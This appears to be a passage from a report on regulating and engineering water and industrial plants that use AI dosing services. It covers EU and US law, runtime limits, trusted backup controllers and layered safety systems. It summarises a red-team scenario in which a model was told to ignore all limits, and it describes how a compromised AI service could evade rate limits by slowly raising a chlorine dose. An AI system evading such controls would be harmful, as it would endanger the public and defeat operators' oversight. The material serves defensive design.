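In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They argued that many government bodies would soon hold details of flaws that had no patch. An intruder could steal this information, or an intelligence agency could use it to spy on people. The concern is greater for industrial plants, which may need months to install a patch after it is released.

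One reply is that attackers already know about any flaw that the manufacturer has to report. The reports also aren't public, and national response teams can delay forwarding them on security grounds. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers to rules on such delays that the European Commission published in December 2025. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer can ask that ENISA receive only part of the information until the national team releases the rest.

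This reply deals well with the fear that reports will alert every attacker, because one group's knowledge of a flaw doesn't make it common knowledge and the details in the reports stay confidential. It deals less well with the risk of theft, since a single platform holding reports of exploited, unpatched flaws is an obvious target. Delays also put the plant at risk, because while a response team withholds a report, the town utility may leave open a connection it could have blocked in an afternoon.

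### Updates, old equipment and missing manufacturers

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide security updates, and run a coordinated disclosure process. Once an update is available, they must also publish information about the flaws it fixes, which should end most silent patches. They must compile an SBOM but don't have to give it to customers.

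The support period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and must be longer for products that can reasonably be expected to stay in use longer. The preamble lists industrial control systems as an example of these longer-lived products. Manufacturers must state the date support ends when they sell the product. If a manufacturer promised only five years of support for a controller that runs for 15, the plant would have no guarantee of new patches for the last ten, so the utility should include the end date in its tender.

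Most existing equipment gets much less protection. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty covers older products, but the duty to fix flaws applies to products sold before December 11, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them. The manufacturer of a PLC bought in 2024 may therefore have to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, but not have to supply a patch.

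The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires a manufacturer that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but no one else has to take over its updates. The Act also largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. It places lighter duties on organisations that give such software sustained support, but ScadaBR seems to have no such organisation, so there may be nobody with a legal duty to report the two ScadaBR flaws that attackers have used.

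Foreign manufacturers that sell in the EU must comply, and importers must check their products before selling them. If a manufacturer ignores the rules, authorities can take its product off the market. This protects future buyers, but plants that already own the product still need a patch.

The Act covers a cloud service only if the product needs its remote processing for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed or commissioned it. The equipment vendor's chlorine add-on probably qualifies. A general-purpose model that another company developed independently probably doesn't, although the equipment vendor must still take care when choosing components. NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, covers many cloud hosts.

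### High-risk AI and its logs

The AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main duties for this group from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, the duties now start on August 2, 2028.

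The chlorine service may not count as a safety component. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could describe the service as a way to save chemicals. The utility could reply that too low a dose would leave microbes in the water, which seems the better argument. But the vendor makes the initial classification, and the utility would have to persuade a regulator to overrule it.

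If the service is high-risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires it to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, but only for logs they control. When the service runs on the vendor's servers, the utility may control no logs, and neither Article 19 nor Article 26 entitles it to a copy of the vendor's.

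Regulators can demand the vendor's logs, and the utility can complain to them, but the Act sets no deadline for regulators to obtain the records. Article 12 also does not specify exactly what a water system's log should contain, so a vendor might leave out the readings.

Article 20 is more directly useful to operators. A vendor that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct it and, where applicable, inform the organisations using it. This comes close to the warning about bad AI advice that the December 2025 guidance only recommends. But a single overdose doesn't necessarily mean the system breaches the Act.

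### The companies behind the AI system

Vendors in the US told the government that they couldn't make model providers accept special contract terms. Article 25 of the AI Act gives European vendors more leverage. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's vendor on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Publicly available open-source tools and components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

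The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaches of these duties. The new wording refers to "providers and operators", which the Act defines. These terms cover a company that sells a general-purpose model but may not cover a small firm that supplies only a specialised dosing model. The written agreement benefits the equipment vendor, so the utility gets no right to question the model provider.

If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general assistant to control a pump, the original vendor must supply documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that customers must not put its system to high-risk use.

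Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have also had to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models. Providers don't have to give it to utilities that only use the finished service.

Older designs are exempt from the high-risk rules until they change significantly. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling new units of the same type and model without complying. A vendor could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. A hosted service may lose the exemption sooner, since replacing its AI model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed, which may help a town that runs its own water plant.

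### Records inside machines

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires machines to log interventions in their safety software and each new version uploaded, and to keep the record of each upload for five years. If AI that can change its own behaviour performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about its safety decisions and retain it for one year.

These logs would be valuable after an accident, but they exist only so that the manufacturer can show a national authority that the machine meets the rules. The regulation gives the operator no right to use them in its own investigation. The regulation does require the machine to make information about its installed safety software easily accessible at all times, so staff could check the version number even if the manufacturer had closed.

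Under the 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act's rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on logging and reporting serious incidents, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Until the Commission writes them, manufacturers won't know exactly which records they must keep.

### The right to a machine's data

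Of the four EU laws, the Data Act gives operators the most direct right to information. The user of a connected machine can ask for the data it generates and the information needed to interpret that data. The company that holds the data, usually the manufacturer, must provide both without undue delay and free of charge. Where relevant and technically feasible, access must be continuous and in real time. The user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as a repair firm.

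This right has applied since September 12, 2025, and covers equipment that was already in use. Connected products sold after September 12, 2026, must also make their data directly accessible to the user where relevant and technically feasible. Direct access is better for a plant because staff can collect the data without asking anyone. Equipment from small manufacturers is generally exempt.

A company can withhold trade secrets if the user won't agree to reasonable measures to protect them. In exceptional cases, it can refuse despite such measures if disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. The parties can also restrict access by contract if that access could undermine the product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. A company that refuses on these grounds has to notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the decision. In November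 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in a separate omnibus, so an operator should check the current wording of the exceptions before relying on them.

The Data Act's preamble excludes information that a company infers or derives from the data through additional investment, for example by using complex proprietary algorithms. For the chlorine service, the utility can probably get the analyser's readings, the pump's speed and the PLC's record of each setpoint it received, but probably not the model's forecasts or intermediate calculations. The setpoint is an algorithm's output, but it is also a command that the machine received and recorded, so the utility has a good argument for including it.

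The Act also makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. The provider has to help move the customer's data, normally within 30 days after a notice period of no more than two months. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for the switch. If the equipment vendor is the cloud host's customer, the right to switch belongs to the vendor.

### The United States protects sharing but doesn't require it

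Mandatory US rules on industrial security mostly apply to operators. CIP-013 applies to grid utilities, and a 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their automated systems and prepare emergency plans. A vendor can refuse to help with either task without breaking those rules. US customers may still benefit when a manufacturer fixes a product for the European market, but EU law gives them no right to the update.

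The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses companies' fear of legal consequences for sharing threat information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies share this information with the government and each other. The law protects companies that follow its rules from some lawsuits and limits how regulators can use what they share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

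The law's protection could help when a vendor wants to warn others about an attack but its lawyers object. It won't persuade a vendor that wants to hide a flaw. It may not cover an AI error that involved no attacker, because the law concerns cybersecurity threats.

The law may also expire on December 11, 2026, when its latest extension ends. Congress originally passed it for ten years, and it has lapsed twice since September 2025 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Industry groups want to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On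 December 3, Senate leaders were still negotiating a government funding bill that could carry other measures (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

If the law lapsed, companies could still share information legally, but their lawyers might take longer to approve it. In July 2026, after attacks on water systems in several states, a coalition of OT security companies argued that shared information lets the government warn other potential victims. Industry associations also told Congress that Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, depends on the law. These groups have an interest in legal protection, but the coalition's point about warnings is sound, since a plant that hasn't been attacked can't learn about attacks elsewhere from its own logs.

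### With every EU law in force

Suppose the water plant is in the EU and the chlorine setpoint jumps at 2:14 one morning in 2029. All four laws apply, and the dosing service counts as high-risk. The Data Act lets the utility request the machine data, though a careful operator would already have much of it. To see what the equipment vendor added before the model answered, the utility would probably have to ask a regulator to obtain the AI Act logs. The regulator might take months, and the logs might be incomplete.

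If an intruder exploited a flaw in the gateway, the manufacturer would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it, and would also have to inform the utility. If the model simply made a mistake, the Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't require a report. None of the four laws clearly entitles the utility to the cloud host's list of administrators who had access that night.

The utility would still be in a stronger position than under voluntary guidance, because the vendor would have to keep some records and could be fined for deleting them. A legal duty helps most when a vendor has the information but would prefer not to share it. Like a contract penalty, a fine does little if the vendor has gone out of business or never recorded the information.

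Laws can also place conflicting demands on a vendor. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days. They also restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with most foreign organisations. The rules can benefit customers elsewhere. Forescout reports that requirements in Chinese law led Mitsubishi to address a vulnerability in September 2025. But under these rules, a manufacturer may also be free to tell the Chinese government about a flaw before it can safely tell a water plant in Europe.

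## Designing the plant so that safety does not depend on the vendor

A plant's design can protect it even when the vendor does nothing, because the operator controls the equipment that keeps the process safe. Contracts and laws, by contrast, protect the plant by changing what the vendor does.

The design rule is to give the AI no credit in the safety analysis, which means assuming that it prevents no accidents and stops no intruders. The operator then asks what would protect the plant if the AI were wrong, under an intruder's control or unavailable. An AI service can become unavailable because of a bankruptcy, a government ban or a cloud outage, and the operator doesn't need to know which.

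This rule still lets operators use AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC take a similar position on language models, which they think almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in plants. AI can make a plant safer, for instance by detecting a failing chlorine analyser hours before the staff do, and the operator can keep that benefit as long as it doesn't remove another protection because of it. A utility that drops its night shift because AI monitors the chlorine has credited the AI as a safeguard, even if its safety documents never mention AI.

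The table starts with the measures that give the AI the least power over the process. The last two measures are worth adding to any of the others.

| Measure | If the AI is wrong | If it is hostile | If it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature out | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Advice only | A person may catch the error | A plausible lie may get through | Staff decide alone |
| Outward-only data | It can't send commands | It can misuse the data | The plant loses its forecasts |
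| Local hosting | No protection | Outsiders can't easily change the model | The model keeps running |
| Setpoint limits | They block large errors | The intruder has to stay within them | The PLC uses a default setpoint |
| Trusted controller | It takes over near danger | The same, if the intruder can't reach it | It runs the process |
| Safety instrumented system | It stops the process | The same, if the intruder can't reach it | It still works |
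| Practised manual operation | Staff take over | Staff take over | Staff take over |

### Leaving the feature out

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose AI. Suppose the dosing service costs $40,000 a year and matches the 19% cut in chemical use credited to K-water. The town utility would need to spend more than $210,000 a year on those chemicals to recover the fee (40,000 / 0.19 ≈ 210,500). Connecting the service and training staff would raise that figure. A plant the size of Hwaseong is much more likely to save money than a small town's plant.

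### Advice only

If the AI only recommends a dose, a person can refuse it. This works when the person has the time and means to check the recommendation. After months of good advice, staff may start entering whatever appears on the screen, and a one-click accept button makes the process nearly automatic. The utility could require a fresh water sample before anyone enters a setpoint more than 0.2 milligrams per litre from the current one.

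### Sending data out but not in

For AI that only reads data, such as a predictive maintenance model, the operator can install a data diode, which is hardware that lets data leave the plant but physically prevents any from coming back. In a common design, a fibre-optic cable has a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the other, so no software on either side can send a signal into the plant through the cable. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, lists diodes among the tools for dividing a plant network into zones.

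Many network connections need the receiver to confirm each message. A data diode blocks those confirmations, so a small server on each side has to imitate the missing half of the exchange. The plant gets no notice when a reading is lost, so the sender usually numbers its messages, which lets the receiver detect gaps.

With a diode in place, the vendor can't sign in to diagnose a fault, and updates have to arrive another way, often on a USB drive or an engineer's laptop. Help Net Security reports that 24% of respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats named compromised removable media as a way into industrial networks, up from 15% a year earlier. Staff should therefore verify the signature on each file and open it on an isolated machine first. CISA's guide doesn't give the price of a diode, so a small utility should ask for a quote that includes the servers and any extra site visits.

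A broker, a server in the buffer network between the plant and the outside world, is a more flexible but weaker option. The plant sends readings to the broker and the AI service collects them there, so the two never connect directly. The dosing service can also leave a recommended setpoint on the broker for the plant's gateway to collect and check. However, an intruder could take over the broker, and any AI that sends setpoints through it still has a path to the pump.

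### Running the model on site

A model that runs on a computer inside the plant can keep working when the vendor's cloud is unavailable. If that computer has no outside connection, nobody can replace the model remotely. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an air-handling plant for industrial dry rooms where a server beside the equipment hosts an assistant built on a language model. Buyers should ask where the model itself runs, because a local server that forwards every question to a remote model still depends on the model provider.

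Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are well suited to local hosting because the developer can't remotely alter or delete the utility's copy. A vendor may also supply a local copy of a closed model, but the software might need to check its licence over the internet. The utility can disconnect the system from the internet for a week during the acceptance test to see whether anything stops working.

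Local hosting keeps the service available, but it doesn't make the doses safe. A model that recommends too much chlorine when hosted in the cloud will do the same when hosted at the plant. The utility also has to maintain the hardware and install security updates. A model that never changes may become less accurate as the plant and its water change, so the utility still needs to repeat its tests.

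### Limits on setpoints

If an AI writes setpoints, the plant needs to limit which ones reach the equipment. Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, flagging unusual values, and having a person approve safety-related changes. The operator should enforce the limits in its own PLC or gateway, because an intruder in the vendor's service could remove any limits set there.

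Suppose the gateway enforces the limits from the regression tests (0.6 to 1.4 milligrams per litre, and changes of at most 0.2 in ten minutes). The 2.5 setpoint that arrived at 2:14 breaks both limits, so the gateway discards it, keeps the current setpoint of 1.0 and alerts the night shift.

Training a model to avoid unsafe actions doesn't replace these limits. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) keeps the safety check outside the learned part of the system, because a penalty during training discourages unsafe actions but can't block them.

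*APEXA* (2026) tested fixed checks on an AI system that can move motors at an X-ray research facility. The researchers ran 50 scenarios with each of four language models, including one in which the model was told to ignore all limits. No unsafe motor command got past the checks in any of the 200 runs. The choice of model made no difference because ordinary code did the checking. However, the researchers chose the scenarios themselves, and a motor with a fixed range of travel is easier to protect than a chemical process.

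The dosing service can cause harm while staying within range and rate limits. It could raise the setpoint from 1.0 to 1.2, raise it to 1.4 ten minutes later, and hold it there for months. The air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep* also limits hourly and cumulative changes and requires a wait between changes. The water utility could require a person to approve any setpoint that differs from the previous week's average by more than 0.1.

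Some commands are harmful only in certain conditions. For example, fully opening a tank's inlet valve is harmless when the tank is nearly empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) calls this problem "state-dependent command safety" in its subtitle. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), which describes AI control of a coating machine, acknowledges that the safety layer has no model of the coating process, so the researchers judge the finished coating separately. A water utility needs laboratory samples for the same reason.

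### A trusted controller near the boundary

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the process, and a simple, trusted controller takes over before the process becomes dangerous. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex but should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup can handle. The backup uses Boeing 747 control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

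Suppose an AI controls the flow into a storage tank at the water plant. The tank has an area of 10 square metres and overflows at a level of 3.0 metres. In the worst case, water enters at 0.10 cubic metres a second and none leaves. The trusted controller can close the inlet valve, but the valve takes five seconds to start moving and then closes evenly over 20 seconds. The latest safe moment to take over follows from these figures:

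1. With the valve fully open, the level rises by 0.10 / 10 = 0.01 metres a second.
2. During the five-second delay, it rises by 0.05 metres.
3. While the valve closes, the average flow is half the maximum, so the level rises by another 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 metres.
4. The total rise is 0.15 metres, so the trusted controller has to take over by 2.85 metres.
5. A margin of 0.10 metres for errors lowers the takeover level to 2.75 metres.

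For any similar tank, the takeover level is

*h* = *H* − (*Q*/*A*)(*d* + *T*/2) − *m*

where *H* is the overflow level, *Q* the worst inflow, *A* the tank's area, *d* the delay, *T* the closing time and *m* the margin. The result is only as good as the estimate of *Q*. If a storm raised the inflow to 0.15 cubic metres a second, the level would rise by 0.225 metres after takeover and stop at 2.975 metres, with almost none of the margin left.

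The trusted controller also has to check the level often enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, allowing for the furthest the process could move between checks. Checking every second would lower the takeover level by another centimetre, and checking every ten seconds by another ten.

The general condition uses two sets of states. The safe set, *S*, contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which the trusted controller can keep the process in *S* from then on:

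*R* = {*x* in *S* : under the trusted controller, every later state is also in *S*}

The AI may keep control only if every state its command could produce before the next check is in *R*. A tank at 2.95 metres with its inlet fully open is in *S* because it hasn't overflowed yet, but it is not in *R*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall.

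The tank calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. The model provider could replace the AI every night without telling anyone, and the tank still wouldn't overflow as long as the sensor, the valve and the trusted controller worked. The utility would need to retest the AI only to check whether it still did its job well.

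Hobbs and colleagues also describe a similar automatic system that saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Applying the idea to a chemical process is harder. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of Sha's 2001 paper, notes that chemical plants usually lack a precise model and that the recoverable set may have to be found by experiment. Chlorine dosing has this problem because its effects are delayed. The utility could change the dose in small steps, record how long the outlet takes to respond, and set its takeover limits with generous margins.

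Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain that in the traditional Simplex design the simple controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. In a plant, a person can then review what happened before turning the AI back on. If the AI automatically regained control at 2.74 metres, the two controllers might swap every few seconds.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup. A town utility has little reason to adopt this design if a simple rule that its own staff understand can close the valve.

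### Layers of protection

The trusted controller can fail as well, so a dangerous process needs further protection. Suppose an overflow would flood a pump room where people work. The level rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and safety engineers call each such event a demand. If the operator will accept a flood only 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years, its protections have to reduce the risk by a factor of

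0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000

If the layers fail independently, the engineer can multiply their failure probabilities:

| Event or layer | Chance that the layer fails | Remaining frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The control loop overfills the tank | – | 0.1 |
| The AI notices | 1 (no credit) | 0.1 |
| An alarm sounds and staff close the inlet | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A separate safety system closes the inlet | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

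IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits how much risk reduction a plant can credit to its ordinary control system. Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the US committee on the standard since 1994, explains the limits in the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast. The plant can credit a protection that runs in that system with reducing risk by no more than a factor of ten. If a failure of the control system created the need for protection, only one protection in the same system can count.

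At the water plant, the alarm and the trusted controller therefore can't both count if they run in the PLC that overfilled the tank. The other factor of 100 can come from a safety instrumented system with its own sensor, logic and valve. Its valve should be faster, because the level may reach 2.90 metres after a normal takeover at 2.75. A valve that starts to move after one second and closes in five would let the level rise by only 0.035 metres, so the safety system could trip at 2.92 metres. Engineers would first need to check that the pipes can withstand the pressure surge from closing so quickly.

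The failure probability of an individual protection layer varies with how well the plant maintains it. In a table for screening risks, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives relief valves a failure probability of 0.01, but the published values it cites range from 0.1 to 0.00001.

The starting figure of 0.1 demands a year is also an assumption. According to another episode of the Kenexis podcast, engineers can't assume that an ordinary control loop will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Marszal considers this pessimistic for random equipment failures, but it may be far too optimistic for an AI. If the AI caused one dangerous rise a month, the tank would face 12 demands a year, and the required reduction would grow from 1,000 to 120,000. Restricting what the AI can command would be easier than adding that much protection.

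### Why the numbers don't apply to attackers

The failure probabilities in the table describe equipment that fails by chance. An intruder can silence the alarm, bypass the safety system and then open the inlet, all at a chosen time. If the intruder can reach all three, the chance that the layers fail together is close to 1, however reliable each one normally is.

Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment for this reason. Marszal's method is to check, for each accident scenario, whether someone could cause the initial failure and defeat every layer of protection through a network. A spring-loaded relief valve prevents this because a remote attacker can't disable it. An overflow pipe could do the same for the tank if the pipe carries water safely outside and is large enough for the worst inflow.

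The size of the chlorine pump can also limit an attack. A plant that treats 100 litres of water a second needs 0.36 kilograms of chlorine an hour to add 1.0 milligram per litre. If the pump can't physically deliver more than 0.72 kilograms an hour, it can't add more than 2.0 milligrams per litre at that flow. But if the flow halves at night and the pump doesn't slow down, the limit doubles to 4.0 milligrams per litre, so the utility may need a smaller pump for the night.

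### Manual operation

Staff can run the process by hand only if they have the skills and the equipment can be operated manually. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and few respondents to the larger SANS survey said they could run their operations safely by hand for more than 48 hours.

The water utility could practise by disconnecting the AI and the automatic dosing rule for a day every few months. Staff would test the water every 30 minutes and adjust the pump at its own control panel. A 48-hour outage would require 96 ten-minute tests, or 16 hours of work. One person per shift could manage that on a quiet weekend, but probably not if the same fault had stopped other equipment. Staff would also learn whether the pump has a working local control or accepts commands only from the network.

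### Zero trust for plants

Zero trust is a security approach similar to the no-credit rule. No user, device or connection gets access merely because it is inside the network, and defenders assume an intruder has already got in. CISA's April 2026 guide adapts this approach to OT. It recommends separating safety systems from control systems, restricting who can write to each data point, and designing each zone to keep working without outside networks. At the water plant, the dosing service would be allowed to write only to the chlorine setpoint.

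The guide also covers recovery. Operators should keep licensed engineering software on site, because a backup of the PLC's program is of little use without the software to load it. They should also have emergency accounts that work when the normal login system fails, and monitor those accounts closely to prevent misuse.

CISA and its partners reject applying office-style zero trust to a whole plant, because many old devices can't support it and suddenly cutting a connection can disrupt the process. They advise operators to decide in advance who may disconnect each system and to work out how long the plant can run with it disconnected. Their guide still relies on the vendor in one case. If a plant can't test a patch on spare equipment, it should ask how the vendor tested it. An operator that gets no answer would have to follow the guide's other advice, to isolate the vulnerable system and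 monitor it more closely.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy, starts with the physical harm an attack could cause. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Guidance* (2023) lists 12 principles, including "planned resiliency with no assumed security". Where possible, engineers remove a hazard or build in a physical limit before they rely on written procedures. A related method from the laboratory starts by assuming that a capable attacker can get past the outer defences, according to 1898 & Co.'s *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber Informed Engineering*.

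*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) divides the work into four steps. Engineers define what the system has to do, list its data and the order in which it uses them, work out what would happen if someone manipulated each stage, and then choose protections. Manipulation can take four forms, which the table applies to the chlorine service.

| Manipulation | At the water plant | Protection on site |
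|---|---|---|
| Blocked data | No new setpoint arrives | The PLC returns to a default setpoint after 15 minutes |
| False input | The analyser appears to read 0.2 when the water contains 1.0 | A second analyser; a pump of limited size |
| False command | A setpoint of 2.5 arrives | Limits in the gateway |
| Corrupted calculation | The service slowly raises the dose | A cumulative limit; laboratory samples |

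A vendor that shuts down its service has the same effect on the plant as an attacker who blocks the data, so one protection covers both. For this analysis, the utility needs a list of the data the service reads and writes, but not the vendor's source code. Lampe and colleagues want equipment makers to document every programmable and networked component. If the vendor won't, the utility can record the traffic itself, but it may miss connections the product rarely uses.

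Lampe and colleagues' worked examples, on small power grids and batteries, show how to do the analysis but don't measure how much it reduces risk. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes the method as a complement to existing cybersecurity standards, so an operator still needs passwords, firewalls and patches.

### Shared vendors and shared sensors

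The trusted controller and the AI may come from the same company, as the water plant's PLC and AI do, so one flaw or stolen password could affect both. One of Sha's conditions for a safe design is that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller. The utility can test part of this on spare equipment by signing in with the AI's account and trying to change the PLC's limits.

A safety system from a different manufacturer is less likely to share a flaw with the control system, but it requires extra training and spare parts. For a tank, a float switch wired directly to the valve may be enough, and it has no software to attack. A standby controller is a poor substitute because, as Marszal explains, it shares firmware and other components with the main controller, so IEC 61511 doesn't treat the two as independent.

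Separate controllers can also fail together if they use the same sensor. If the tank's only level sensor sticks at 2.0 metres, the AI keeps filling the tank and the trusted controller never takes over. Even two sensors in the same dirty water can clog at the same time. The utility could pair an electronic sensor with a float, and compare its chlorine analyser with regular hand tests.

### How much benefit is left

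Every limit on the AI also reduces what it can save. In the tank example, the AI can use 2.75 of the 3.0 metres, a loss of about 8%. If the valve took 120 seconds to close, the takeover level would fall to 2.25 metres and the loss would rise to 25%. The utility could recover some of the lost range by buying a faster valve. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which recalculates the recoverable set as conditions change and chooses among several backup controllers. In tests on path-following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults.

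Before paying for a full year of the chlorine service, the utility can measure how much the limits reduce its savings. It can run the service in advice-only mode for a few months, record each recommended dose, and calculate the savings with and without the limits. If the limits cut the saving from 19% to 9.5%, the utility would have to spend about $421,000 a year on chemicals to recover the $40,000 fee. If it spends less than that, it should keep its ordinary control rule instead of loosening the limits to recover the fee.
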